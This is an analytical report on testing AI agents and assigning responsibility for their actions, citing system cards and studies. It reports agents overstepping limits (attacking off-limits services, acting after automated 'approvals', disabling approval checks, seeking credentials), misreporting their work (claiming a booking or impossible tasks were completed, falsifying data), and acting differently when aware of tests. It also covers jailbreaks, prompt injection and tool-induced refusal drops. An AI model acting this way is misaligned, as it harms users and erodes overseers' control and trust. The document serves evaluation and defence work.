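| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

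Ordinary users have the confirmation policy by default, and with it the rate of unauthorised transactions is 7.4% for the old model and 4.3% for the new one. Without the policy, the rates are 38.0% and 6.8%. Adding the policy to the old model helped almost as much as switching to the new model without it. An integrator that builds on either model with its own instructions and leaves out the policy should expect results closer to the rates without it.

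A good score on a lab's own test may not carry over to a similar test by someone else. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tested models by placing an off-limits service next to very hard hacking exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the service in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI cautioned that this result did not prove Astra would respect every boundary.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, then simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Integrators should therefore state a task's limits in the agent's instructions. Testers should also try instructions that leave those limits vague, since many customers will write them that way.

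### Whether the agent asks first

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI measured "confirmation recall", which is how often the agent asked the user for confirmation before actions that required it. The overall score was 91.0%, but OpenAI believes this understates the agent's performance because the test wrongly counted many correct runs as failures. Among critical actions, the agent asked before 100% of financial transactions and permission changes, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

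Recall only covers cases where the agent should have asked. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, so a lab should also count unnecessary requests during routine tasks.

After asking for permission, the agent must also wait for a real answer. OpenAI reports that in the UK institute's hacking exercises, Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead (27%) after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning identified the messages as automated. A tester could send the household-bills agent an out-of-office reply when it asks to cancel a contract, and pass the agent only if the contract is still running afterwards.

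Small tests need particular caution because they can miss frequent failures. OpenAI manually tested ChatGPT agent on eight tasks in which it might share sensitive data by mistake, and it passed all eight. An agent that failed 30% of such tasks would still pass all eight about 6% of the time.

### The same tasks in two environments

In 2026 the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested how agents handle sensitive data when nobody is attacking them. Baek and colleagues describe the 12 scenarios, all routine jobs such as welcoming new staff, handling refunds and booking flights. Each institute contributed six scenarios, and both ran all 12 ten times on each of the same three models. Each scenario had 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, some for doing the job correctly and others for handling data safely. A fourth model played the user and, with separate instructions, graded the runs.

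Each institute built its own test environment. Singapore used simulated or locally installed tools, while Korea also used some live services. The agent could converse normally with the simulated user in Singapore's version, but had to call a tool to ask a question in Korea's. The table shows the share of runs that met every criterion.

| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's environment | Korea's environment |
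|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's six | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's six | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea's six | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea's six | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Most of the differences are small, but Model B lost 23 points on Singapore's scenarios when it moved to Korea's environment. Its handling of data barely changed, with 100% of runs fully safe in one environment and 98.3% in the other, but it did the whole job correctly in a smaller share of runs. The study can't show which difference between the environments caused this, but an integrator could easily make similar changes without thinking of them as safety decisions.

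A test result therefore applies to a particular combination of model, harness and permissions. Codex in the cloud has network access switched off by default, which OpenAI says reduces the risk of prompt injection, so a user who switches it on has a different agent from the one with default settings. Results also depend on safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released to the public as Fable, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and to approved organisations as Mythos. A refusal rate for hacking tasks measured on one shouldn't appear in a declaration for the other.

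The joint test also supports scoring ability and safety separately. In one scenario, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must keep private. In Singapore's environment, Models A and C met all the correctness criteria in every run, but none of their runs was fully safe.

The opposite problem arises when an agent fails too early to do any harm, such as when it can't leak anything in an email because it never sends one. Baek and colleagues left safety criteria out of the score when this happened and reported how often they did so. For Model C on Korea's scenarios, they left out 2.5% of safety criteria in Singapore's environment and 19.1% in Korea's. Without these rates, a reader could mistake an agent that often got stuck for a careful one.

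An agent's score should not rest on what the agent reports. In the flight-booking scenario, one agent clicked the payment button and said it could see a message confirming payment, although the browser still showed the payment page. It then put two flights in a real calendar and told the user the booking was complete. Baek and colleagues caught this because they recorded every tool call and result.

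### Unrealistic tasks and models that notice the test

Invented tasks can be harder or easier than real work. OpenAI designed its workplace tasks to provoke mistakes, so Astra's 4.3% rate of unauthorised transactions on them can't be taken as its rate in ordinary work. The tasks are more useful for comparing models and settings, and for finding the kinds of mistake a customer might see.

To get closer to real use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex. It kept each conversation up to the last step, had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new ending, and used another model to simulate the tools. A judge model then had to distinguish the new endings from the originals. It labeled Astra's version as the original 42.6% of the time, where 50% would be chance. The method suits a company with many past agent tasks, but OpenAI warns that its staff's coding work differs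 from what customers do. A lab launching a household agent would need records from a trial with households, collected with their consent.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or it may behave worse because it assumes its actions will have no consequences. In the joint test by Singapore and Korea, one agent could not open the flight-booking site, decided that it was in "a demo/test environment" and set out to create mock reservation details for the calendar. Baek and colleagues rarely saw models state such suspicions, and only in the flight-booking scenario.

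Newer models show awareness of being tested more often in some evaluations. In the replayed Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI checked whether this explained Astra's better results by removing every task in which either model showed awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious problems than Sol. The check is useful, but it can't exclude tasks where a model was aware of the test without expressing it in its reasoning.

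Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found awareness in 50.6% of its samples of Astra at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

Anthropic used tools that examine the internal state of Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found 43% of its automated audit transcripts scored at a level indicating that the model's awareness of being evaluated had shaped a choice it made. The article criticizes the system card for giving little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect. A lab could get some of this information by running the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as few as possible, and publishing the difference.

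### Rare and costly actions

An average success rate counts every failure equally. Suppose one version of the household-bills agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 tasks, each costing a customer $5. A second version makes two errors, but each commits a customer to an unwanted $600 contract. The second version succeeds more often, 99.8% of the time instead of 98%, yet its mistakes cost $1,200 instead of $100. A lab should report the worst outcomes separately, with both a count and a description.

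OpenAI did this for the replayed Codex tasks. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's 54,218 runs for serious misbehaviour, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, a company running 10,000 similar tasks a day could expect about six serious flags daily. In one of Astra's runs, a user wanted an hourly helper that would fix failing code checks and merge the results once they met certain conditions. Astra gave the helper every available action in the connected services and turned off approval for each one. Although Astra had fewer serious flags overall, the monitor flagged it more often than Sol for searching for credentials such as passwords.

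Small tests will usually miss rare failures. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. If Apollo had stopped after 100 runs, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsified data. To be 95% confident that an agent makes a certain mistake less than once in 1,000 tasks, a lab needs about 3,000 runs without that mistake.

A lab can get more from those runs by starting each one just before the dangerous step, as OpenAI did when it began a test at the moment of a refusal. For the household-bills agent, each run could start on the page where a supplier offers a lower price for a two-year commitment. The tester would then learn how the agent handles such offers, but would need other data to estimate how often customers see them.

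For the highest-stakes actions, a hold in the harness is easier to test than the model's judgement. An engineer can send the harness contract requests in every form it accepts and check that none goes through without approval. This takes far fewer than 3,000 runs, and the result still applies if the lab replaces the model but keeps the same harness. However, the hold works only if the harness can identify a contract. An agent that can click anywhere on a screen may accept an offer with a click that the harness can't distinguish from any other, so its maker would still need the longer test of the model's judgement.

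## Deciding which chat tests can be dropped or given less weight

A lab that declares a release to be an agent has many new tests to run, so it may look for ways to cut back on the tests designed for chat. These tests check, for example, whether a model explains how to make a weapon, flatters its users or favours a political party. xAI and OpenAI have both published their reasons for keeping, dropping or giving less weight to such tests for coding agents.

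### What xAI kept and dropped

Grok Code Fast 1 is a model for writing software inside a harness. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (August 2025) acknowledges that people could also use it as a general chat model, within a harness or through the API. xAI therefore repeated the tests it had run on Grok 4, an earlier model, except those for political bias, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It gave no separate reason for dropping any of the three.

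xAI kept MASK, a test of dishonesty. MASK counts the share of questions on which a model has a consistent belief but explicitly contradicts it. Grok Code Fast 1 did this on 71.9% of questions, more often than Grok 4. xAI suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because it taught the model to answer every query that didn't show clear intent to do something prohibited. It judged that the result posed no serious concern for now, since it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant.

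That expectation was only a forecast, since xAI offered the model through partner companies and its API, and the card describes no measure that would stop a customer from building a general assistant on it.

Honesty also matters in coding, because a programmer relies on the agent to report truthfully whether the program works. xAI ran MASK through the API without a harness, so the 71.9% result doesn't measure how often the model misreports its own work, and the card has no other test of deception. xAI could have tested honesty in a harness too, as it did with knowledge relevant to biological weapons and hacking, where it expected tools such as search to make the model more capable.

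A lab that discounts a bad MASK score because its model is little used for chat would have to discount a good score too. Labs should therefore decide how much weight a test deserves before they see the result.

### How OpenAI's reasoning changed

OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (May 2025) covers codex-1, the model that powered the Codex coding agent at the time. OpenAI described the model as "not intended or expected to be used in general-purpose chat applications", but still tested its refusals because "it can operate conversationally". The model scored between 0.96 and 1 in all 13 categories of forbidden content, and 0.98 on StrongReject, a test of resistance to jailbreaks.

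In September, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) repeated the statement about intended use for GPT-5-Codex, but no longer gave the model's ability to converse as the reason for testing it. OpenAI still made the content tests harder because its models were scoring close to the maximum on the old ones. GPT-5-Codex scored 0.719 on threatening harassment, compared with 0.755 for the general model, GPT-5-thinking.

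The reasoning changed more sharply in November. In the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it was publishing chat scores to give outsiders more insight into frontier AI and to follow its usual practice. It did not believe the scores reflected real-world risk for a coding model, and it promised not to deploy the model in any general chat application.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) repeated this position in December. GPT-5.2-Codex did worse on StrongReject than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI called acceptable because it did not expect conversational deployments. In February 2026, OpenAI showed only some of the chat results for GPT-5.3-Codex, and the card had no StrongReject section. Over nine months, OpenAI went from treating chat tests as a precaution to treating them mainly as disclosure.

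OpenAI still tested GPT-5.3-Codex in chat where it thought the danger was greatest, checking how the model handled cybersecurity requests in both chat and agentic interactions. The UK AI Security Institute also spent about ten hours looking for jailbreaks and found a single user message that succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden cybersecurity requests within 200 attempts. Someone can type such a message to a coding agent as easily as to a chatbot, so declaring that a model is for coding is a poor reason to drop jailbreak tests.

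OpenAI's promise about deployment also covered only its own products. OpenAI planned to offer GPT-5.3-Codex through the API, including to customers with many end users, who could put the model in a chat product.

Chat tests are prominent again in the cards for later general-purpose models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers forbidden content, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health and accidental data destruction in one section on baseline safety. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes tests of forbidden content alongside tests of destructive actions and whether the model asks for confirmation when operating a computer. For Astra, OpenAI reports improvements on harmful requests in agentic settings and on difficult requests drawn from actual use. It also checked whether the model applied suitable limits for users under 18.

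These models combine work that OpenAI had previously split between chat and coding models. For example, GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first general-purpose model to receive the safeguards OpenAI requires for high cybersecurity capability, and those safeguards built on the ones for GPT-5.3-Codex. A lab that sells one model for both uses, as OpenAI does with Astra, can't excuse a poor chat score by pointing to the coding product.

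### What a lab saves by dropping a test

The best argument for dropping a chat test is that it may be irrelevant to the model's intended use. A model's political leanings matter little when it is fixing a payroll program, and testers could use the time saved to check whether it deletes payroll records.

A chat score can also mislead readers. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 0.519 on mental health, compared with 0.684 for GPT-5.1-thinking. OpenAI deliberately built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the score doesn't mean that the coding model mishandles almost half of all ordinary conversations about mental health.

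OpenAI later addressed this problem by adding estimates based on representative conversations. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy, or about one violation in 2,100 outputs. A lab could use people's conversations with an agent to make the same kind of estimate.

It is also risky to guess which tests matter. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored lower than the general model on mental health but matched or beat it in the other 12 categories, including emotional reliance, where it scored 0.917 against 0.785. OpenAI could hardly have predicted that exception without running the tests.

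Cost is a weaker argument for dropping chat tests, at least automated ones, because skipping one saves a lab very little. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) ran about 17,500 agent tests on six models for roughly $120 in API fees. Expert testing is far more expensive, so a lab can save a lot by directing its experts to the most relevant risks. OpenAI reports that outside testers spent 3,526 hours trying to defeat one of the cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

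Dropping a chat test can also leave a gap in the evaluation, because customers may confide in an agent while it works. A customer who asks the household-bills agent to cancel her phone contract may add that she is deep in debt and sees no way out, and the agent's reply matters as much as a chat assistant's would.

Some traits that chat tests measure also affect an agent's work. In early testing, OpenAI found that Codex often claimed to have finished very difficult or impossible tasks, such as changing code that didn't exist. OpenAI then penalised the model in training when its reports did not match its actions. The share of artificial tasks on which it correctly admitted that it couldn't finish rose from 15% to 85%. These tasks are a much more useful honesty test for a coding agent than MASK, and a customer can act on the finding that the model still failed to admit this in 15% of them.

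### Whether chat refusals carry over to tools

The Grok card gives little support for treating a good chat score as evidence that an agent is safe. xAI reports an answer rate of 0.00 for harmful chat requests, even with jailbreaks, but a rate of 17.0% on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents.

However, these results don't show that the tools caused the difference, because the prompts were different. xAI built its chat test around serious crimes that its policy prohibits, while AgentHarm comes from outside researchers. Under xAI's policy, the model should refuse only when a user clearly intends serious harm, so Grok Code Fast 1 might have answered some of the AgentHarm requests in chat as well. A fair comparison has to use the same requests in both settings.

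Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, did this with AgentHarm requests and eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. In the first version, they asked each model to reply in text without tools. In another, they showed it the relevant tools but still asked for a prose reply. In the last, they told it to use the tools to carry out the request. The table shows how often five of the models refused.

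| Model | Chat without tools | Tools visible, prose requested | Tool use requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

In chat, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B look equally safe. With tools, Gemma refused 78.0% of the requests and Llama 9.6%. Across all eight models, refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower with tools than in chat, and the chat ranking poorly predicted the ranking with tools.

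Much of the fall in refusals occurred as soon as the model could see the tools, before anyone told it to use them. Instructions that described the model as an agent had little consistent effect when it had no tools. An integrator that connects tools to a chat model may therefore weaken its refusals, even if the product is still declared a chat assistant.

Differences in method could account for part of the gap. Rodríguez and colleagues had to word the instructions differently in each setting. They also used a judge model to grade the chat replies but looked for particular tool calls in the agent runs.

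*Tool Specifications Matter* offers a possible explanation for the effect of visible tools. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot but only 3% of the same requests as an agent. They traced most of the drop to the structured format in which harnesses usually describe tools. When they rewrote the descriptions as plain text, harmful and harmless requests became easier to tell apart in the model's internal activity. They then added a safety check that reads the plain-text version before the agent acts, and the average refusal rate across four models rose from 23.8% to 70.6%.

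Other experiments also found a gap, though its size varied widely:

- **Requests already refused in chat:** Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, counted how many of these led to an unsafe tool call when they posed them again with tools. The share ranged from 10% to 52% across five open-weight models. Safety reminders cut it from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. The tool versions of the prompts named specific tools, which may have encouraged the calls.
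- **Urgent requests:** In *Same Intent, Different Actions*, Kim (2026) gave three Qwen3 models 52 harmful tasks in Korean. None of the models gave an unsafe response without tools, so the chat test could not tell them apart. With tools, average violation rates ranged from 2.0% to 6.1%, and the largest model reached 15.4% when the request sounded urgent.
- **Ordinary requests that break a rule:** Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, set a limit of $1,000 per bank transfer and banned splitting payments to avoid it. In one example, a model refused in chat to send $2,000, but with tools it sent $1,000 twice. Llama 3.1 70B never gave advice that broke the policy in text, yet with tools it broke or tried to break the policy in up to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed. The abstract reports perfect compliance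 in text for both models tested, but the results show Mistral 7B breaking the policy in up to 18% of text-only cases.

Most of these models are small or old, and the gap may be narrower for stronger ones. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models harmful requests that combined text and images. Every model failed to refuse more often with tools, but the rate rose only from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The tools only helped the models analyse images, for example by zooming in or reading text, so the experiment measured harmful answers rather than harmful actions and is weak evidence about an agent that can send money.

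Cartagena and Teixeira tested forbidden actions on stronger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They scored the text and the tool calls from the same run, so they had no separate chat condition. When its instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden tool call in 79.3% of the runs in which its final text refused the request. Even with explicit safety instructions, there were 219 cases across the six models in which the model refused in text but made a forbidden tool call.

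None of these experiments includes Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the size of the gap for the newest models is uncertain. But the direction of the gap is consistent enough that a lab shouldn't substitute a good chat score for an agent test. OpenAI added a similar caution to the Astra card in September 2026, writing that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

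An agent test can't replace a chat test either. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open-weight models a tool for fetching web pages and asked them to use it for harmful purposes. Mistral-7B used the tool for only 7.8% of the requests, but it often answered from its training instead, and 67.2% of all its responses were harmful. A test that counted only tool calls would have missed most of the harmful responses.

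Training models to refuse harmful chat requests also makes agents safer to some extent. When Nawal and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, some of them also made fewer harmful tool calls while still using the tool for harmless requests. A lab therefore has good reason to keep improving chat refusals, as long as it separately measures the effect on actions.

### A rule for each test

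For each chat test, the lab should consider whether someone could bring about the behaviour in the product it sells, and whether the trait could affect the agent's work. It can then make one of three decisions:

- **Keep** the test if users can have the same kind of conversation with the agent.
- **Adapt** it to the harness if the trait matters but would appear in the agent's actions or reports.
- **Drop** it only if neither applies, and then publish the reason and enforce a limit that keeps the product out of that use.

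The table applies this rule to the household-bills agent.

| Chat test | Decision | Reason or new version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Keep, and repeat with tools | Customers can type any request, and a refusal in chat may not prevent the action. |
| Jailbreaks | Keep, and repeat with tools | Customers can send the same messages to an agent. |
| Self-harm and mental health | Keep | Customers in debt may write about their distress. |
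| Dishonesty | Adapt | Make a cancellation impossible, and check whether the agent admits that it failed. |
| Sycophancy | Adapt | Have the customer insist on the wrong notice period, and check whether the agent corrects her before it cancels. |
| Persuasion | Adapt | Have a supplier offer a poor deal, and check whether the agent's summary pushes the customer to accept it. |
| Political bias | Drop | The agent handles only bills, and the harness turns away political questions. |

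xAI dropped all three of the tests in the last rows. For a coding agent, sycophancy is the hardest of these to justify dropping. A programmer may be wrong about what is causing a fault, and an agent that agrees with her will change the wrong code.

A maker that drops a test because the harness limits what reaches the agent needs to check that the limit works. For example, the maker of the household-bills agent could send it 300 political questions in varied wording. If the harness rejects all of them, the maker can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar questions would get through.

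A lab that sells a model through an API usually can't restrict it to agent use, because customers decide what to build. The lab should therefore run the full set of chat tests even if it declares the model to be for agents. It can still give some of those tests less weight when deciding whether to release its own coding product, for example by accepting a lower score on a political bias test. It should set that lower pass mark in advance and publish the model's score, so that an integrator planning a chat product can apply a stricter pass mark.

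Rarity alone is not a good reason to drop a test. Suppose that users mention suicide in one in 10,000 sessions with the household-bills agent. With a million sessions a month, that is 100 conversations in which a bad reply could contribute to a death. The maker should keep that test however small the share is, but it could reasonably drop a test for tax policy questions that come up just as often.

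The lab should review each dropped test when it adds a tool, opens an API or finds that people are using the agent for conversation. Suppose the maker of the household-bills agent removes the topic filter because it blocks too many genuine questions about energy subsidies. The filter was the reason for dropping the political bias test, so the maker should run that test before releasing the new version.

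## Dividing duties among developer, integrator, deployer and user

The topic filter on the household-bills agent protects customers only while someone maintains it, but the lab, the software firm, the bank and the customer can each assume that another is doing so. The sensible rule is to assign each safeguard to a party that can operate it. Instead, contracts for agent products mostly make the user responsible for whatever the agent does.

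### Who can operate each safeguard

In its June 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum calls agent security a shared responsibility. The Forum represents AI developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and it asks more of deployers than of developers. It says deployers should isolate the agent, give it no more access than it needs, watch for unusual behaviour and, "where appropriate", keep audit logs. It says developers "can anticipate" how others will deploy their models and have "ongoing work to do" against prompt injection. The list of duties includes a definition of firms that supply tools and harnesses but assigns them no duties, although the Forum later describes the harness as a natural place for monitoring, logging and enforcement.

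The table gives a more specific division for the household-bills agent.

| Safeguard | Who should operate it | What they need from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | The lab | Reports of attacks and failures from the software firm and the bank |
| Tool permissions | The software firm sets the maximum, and the bank and customer can reduce it | The lab's test results for each kind of tool |
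| Isolation | The software firm, if it hosts the agent's computer | The bank's list of suppliers that the agent must reach |
| Confirmations | The software firm builds the hold, and the customer decides | The price and end date from the supplier's own page |
| Monitoring | The software firm watches tool calls, and the bank watches complaints | The lab's warnings about new attacks |
| Logs | The software firm | The bank's record of what the customer agreed to |
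| Incident response | The bank suspends the service and tells customers, the software firm disables the tool, and the lab corrects the model | Named contacts and deadlines in the contracts |

The software firm appears in most rows because every action passes through its harness. The lab can make the model less likely to obey hidden text, but it doesn't know which accounts a customer has connected. The bank knows the customer but may be unable to change how the harness treats a click unless its contract with the software firm gives it that control. In the EU, a bank that changes the agent's purpose may also take on the provider's duties under Article 25 of the AI Act.

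The Forum's brief describes a useful way to check an agent's permissions, based on what some security specialists call the "lethal trifecta". An agent is especially likely to leak private data if it can read that data, reads material written by strangers, and can send messages to outsiders. The household-bills agent does all three. The software firm could remove much of the danger by letting the agent message only suppliers the customer has connected. That limit would hold even if a prompt injection succeeded, and neither the lab nor the customer could enforce it.

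The streaming company can help too, for example by offering agents a login that lets them cancel a plan but not buy one. However, it may prefer to block agents entirely. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose requiring platforms to admit any agent that meets a certified standard, including explicit authorisation, auditable records and a way for the user to withdraw access, while letting them refuse other agents. This rule would give the software firm a commercial reason to build the safeguards in the table.

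### What the contracts assign

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) include a section on Dots, added around the product's launch. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the change to 30 September in *Apps Used At Own Risk*. Anthropic sets out the user's responsibilities for its Cowork agent in a help page, *Use Claude Cowork safely*, and in its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Google does so in help pages for auto browse, which lets Gemini operate the Chrome browser (*Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*), and for Spark, a personal agent that can use auto browse (*Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*).

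The table compares the consumer versions. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, in this case the company's.

| | Dots | Claude Cowork | Gemini auto browse and Spark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | The user answers for them and must report errors to the payment provider | The user answers for them | In auto browse, the user answers even for unexpected purchases |
| Messages | The user answers for content the dot shares | The user answers for messages and published content | A general clause on auto browse covers them, and both products aim to ask before sending |
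| Deletions | A general clause on the dot's actions covers them | The user answers for changes to data, and Cowork asks before permanently deleting files, except when it operates the screen | The general clause covers them in auto browse, and both products aim to ask before changing data |
| Required supervision | Set clear instructions and limits, and review actions and messages | Match oversight to the stakes | Supervise important and sensitive tasks closely |
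| Cap on the company's liability | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater |
| Who owes an indemnity | Businesses | Every user | Businesses |

Google's liability cap comes from its general terms, which also govern Gemini as a chat product, according to Loyal Agents' April 2026 comparison, *Express disclaimer*. Those terms don't limit liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, according to the clause reproduced by ConductAtlas.

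The same caps apply whether the product is used as a chat assistant or as an agent. Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or Google and $120 from Anthropic, if the caps hold. Those sums might cover the loss from a bad answer about a notice period, but not the unwanted $600 contract that an agent could sign. The law limits how far a company can use such terms against people it has injured.

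The duty to check changes more than the caps do. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), a ChatGPT user must evaluate an answer before using or sharing it. She has the chance to do so because a wrong notice period has no effect until she acts on it. The section on Dots makes her responsible for reviewing actions, some of which the dot will already have taken. Anthropic covers both cases in one sentence, telling users not to rely on "any Outputs or Actions" without independently confirming their accuracy. Checking an action after it has happened may only tell her what went wrong.

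A product can also move between chat and agent use without a change of contract. Anthropic is merging chat and Cowork into one message box on its individual paid plans. OpenAI's terms make users solely responsible for actions they take through apps connected to ChatGPT, such as requesting a restaurant reservation, so a chat product with apps already carries the risks of an agent.

The duty to supervise is hardest to meet with scheduled tasks. Google warns that if a Spark schedule runs while the user is offline, she may be unable to stop an unintended action. Anthropic advises against scheduling purchases or messages in Cowork, yet holds the user responsible for whatever a scheduled task does. Both companies promote their agents as able to work while the user is away, so relying on her to watch them is odd. Blocking purchases in scheduled tasks by default would protect her better than advising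 against them.

Business contracts pass responsibility further down the chain. Google's *Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience- Essentials Additional Terms of Service* make the customer "solely responsible" for deciding whether an agent suits the job, authorising its access and supervising it, and for everything it does. The customer may then pass that responsibility to its own users, as Dartmouth College does in its *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*. Shops have begun to protect themselves too. TechSpot reports that the US retailer Target changed its terms in March 2026 so that purchases by an authorised shopping agent count as the customer's own, even when the agent makes a mistake.

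OpenAI promises to indemnify its API and Enterprise customers against claims that output infringes someone's intellectual property. A customer loses this protection by disabling or ignoring relevant safety features, and OpenAI's beta services carry no indemnity. The software firm should therefore check whether each tool it uses is in beta, and shouldn't assume that the indemnity covers an agent's bad purchases.

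Loyal Agents compared four consumer chat products, including xAI's Grok, and found that none had terms in which the company accepted a duty of loyalty or care. But a company further down the chain can promise more than the lab does. The bank could agree to refund any contract that the agent accepts without approval, and seek a matching promise from the software firm. The firm would then lose money when its hold on unapproved contracts failed, which gives it a good reason to test the hold.

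### Whether approval transfers responsibility

Suppose the agent shows a customer a two-year electricity contract with its price and end date, and she clicks "approve". There is a good case that she is now responsible for the choice. She alone in the chain knows whether she plans to move house next year. If the bank had to pay whenever she regretted a choice, she would have less reason to read the screen and the bank would have less reason to offer the service. Herbosch would also hold an informed user like her responsible.

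That argument depends on her having made a decision. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that users may click through requests without thinking, which creates an "illusion of oversight". If an agent asks for approval 40 times and each request takes 30 seconds to read carefully, the customer spends 20 minutes supervising a task she delegated to save time. According to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, which describes an earlier agent, users could review each proposed task or press "Confirm all". A record of that click does not prove that she read the list she accepted.

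None of these companies reports how often users approve a harmful action by mistake, so it is hard to say how quickly attention declines. The software firm could run a trial in which it puts a wrong end date on one approval screen and counts how many customers object, with the harness set to stop the contract whatever they answer. If half approve it, the firm can't treat approval as an adequate safeguard against that error.

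More attention wouldn't help with actions that users can't judge. The customer can compare two prices, but she can't tell whether a command will erase a folder or whether a supplier's page contains hidden instructions. Anthropic says Cowork users "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command" and should watch for unexpected patterns instead. This advice is realistic, but it weakens any claim that users accept each action by letting it proceed. Herbosch argues on economic grounds that the developer is usually the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

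Companies are also replacing some user approvals with software. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced that a classifier would by default check the browser agent's actions against the user's request, so users no longer had to approve each one. In tests with stronger attacks, 3.8% of the injections that reached Claude Opus 5 succeeded without added safeguards, and none succeeded with both the classifier and probes that scan web content for injections. With both safeguards, the rate for Fable 5 was 0.3%.

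Against prompt injection, the classifier may well be safer than asking a tired user for approval. But the tests didn't compare it with human approval, or measure ordinary mistakes such as choosing the wrong tariff. If the classifier allows a harmful action that the user never saw, Anthropic can't hold her responsible on the grounds that she approved it, and would need another reason, such as her decision to use the product at all. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude in Chrome*, purchases and irreversible actions still require her approval, and those are the decisions she is best able to make.

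Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, a study of US tort law, proposes that an agent should describe any high-risk action and obtain confirmation before taking it. High-risk actions include those that are irreversible, financially significant, legally consequential or likely to affect other people. Yao points out that coding agents already ask before technical steps such as running a command or opening a network connection. But an agent may not need any unusual technical permission to make a legal commitment, so a system that checks only for technical risk could allow the commitment without asking for confirmation.

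For the household-bills agent, a meaningful approval would cover one binding act and come before it, and the request would show terms taken directly from the supplier. Refusing would have to be as easy as accepting, and silence would count as a refusal. The software firm would handle technical risks itself and send few enough requests for people to read them. Under those conditions, the customer could fairly bear the cost of choosing a poor tariff, but she shouldn't bear the cost of an injection that altered the figures on her screen.

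The same reasoning applies when a user turns approvals off. Yao would assign a user more of the fault if they made an informed and specific choice to use autonomous mode, in proportion to the risk they accepted. That choice wouldn't cover everything the agent did afterward. For example, a user who lets an agent send replies on its own hasn't agreed to let it invent damaging claims about a third party.

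### From a chatbot's words to an agent's acts

Companies that deploy a system have tried to avoid responsibility for it too. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* began when Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. He bought full-price tickets, flew and applied, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

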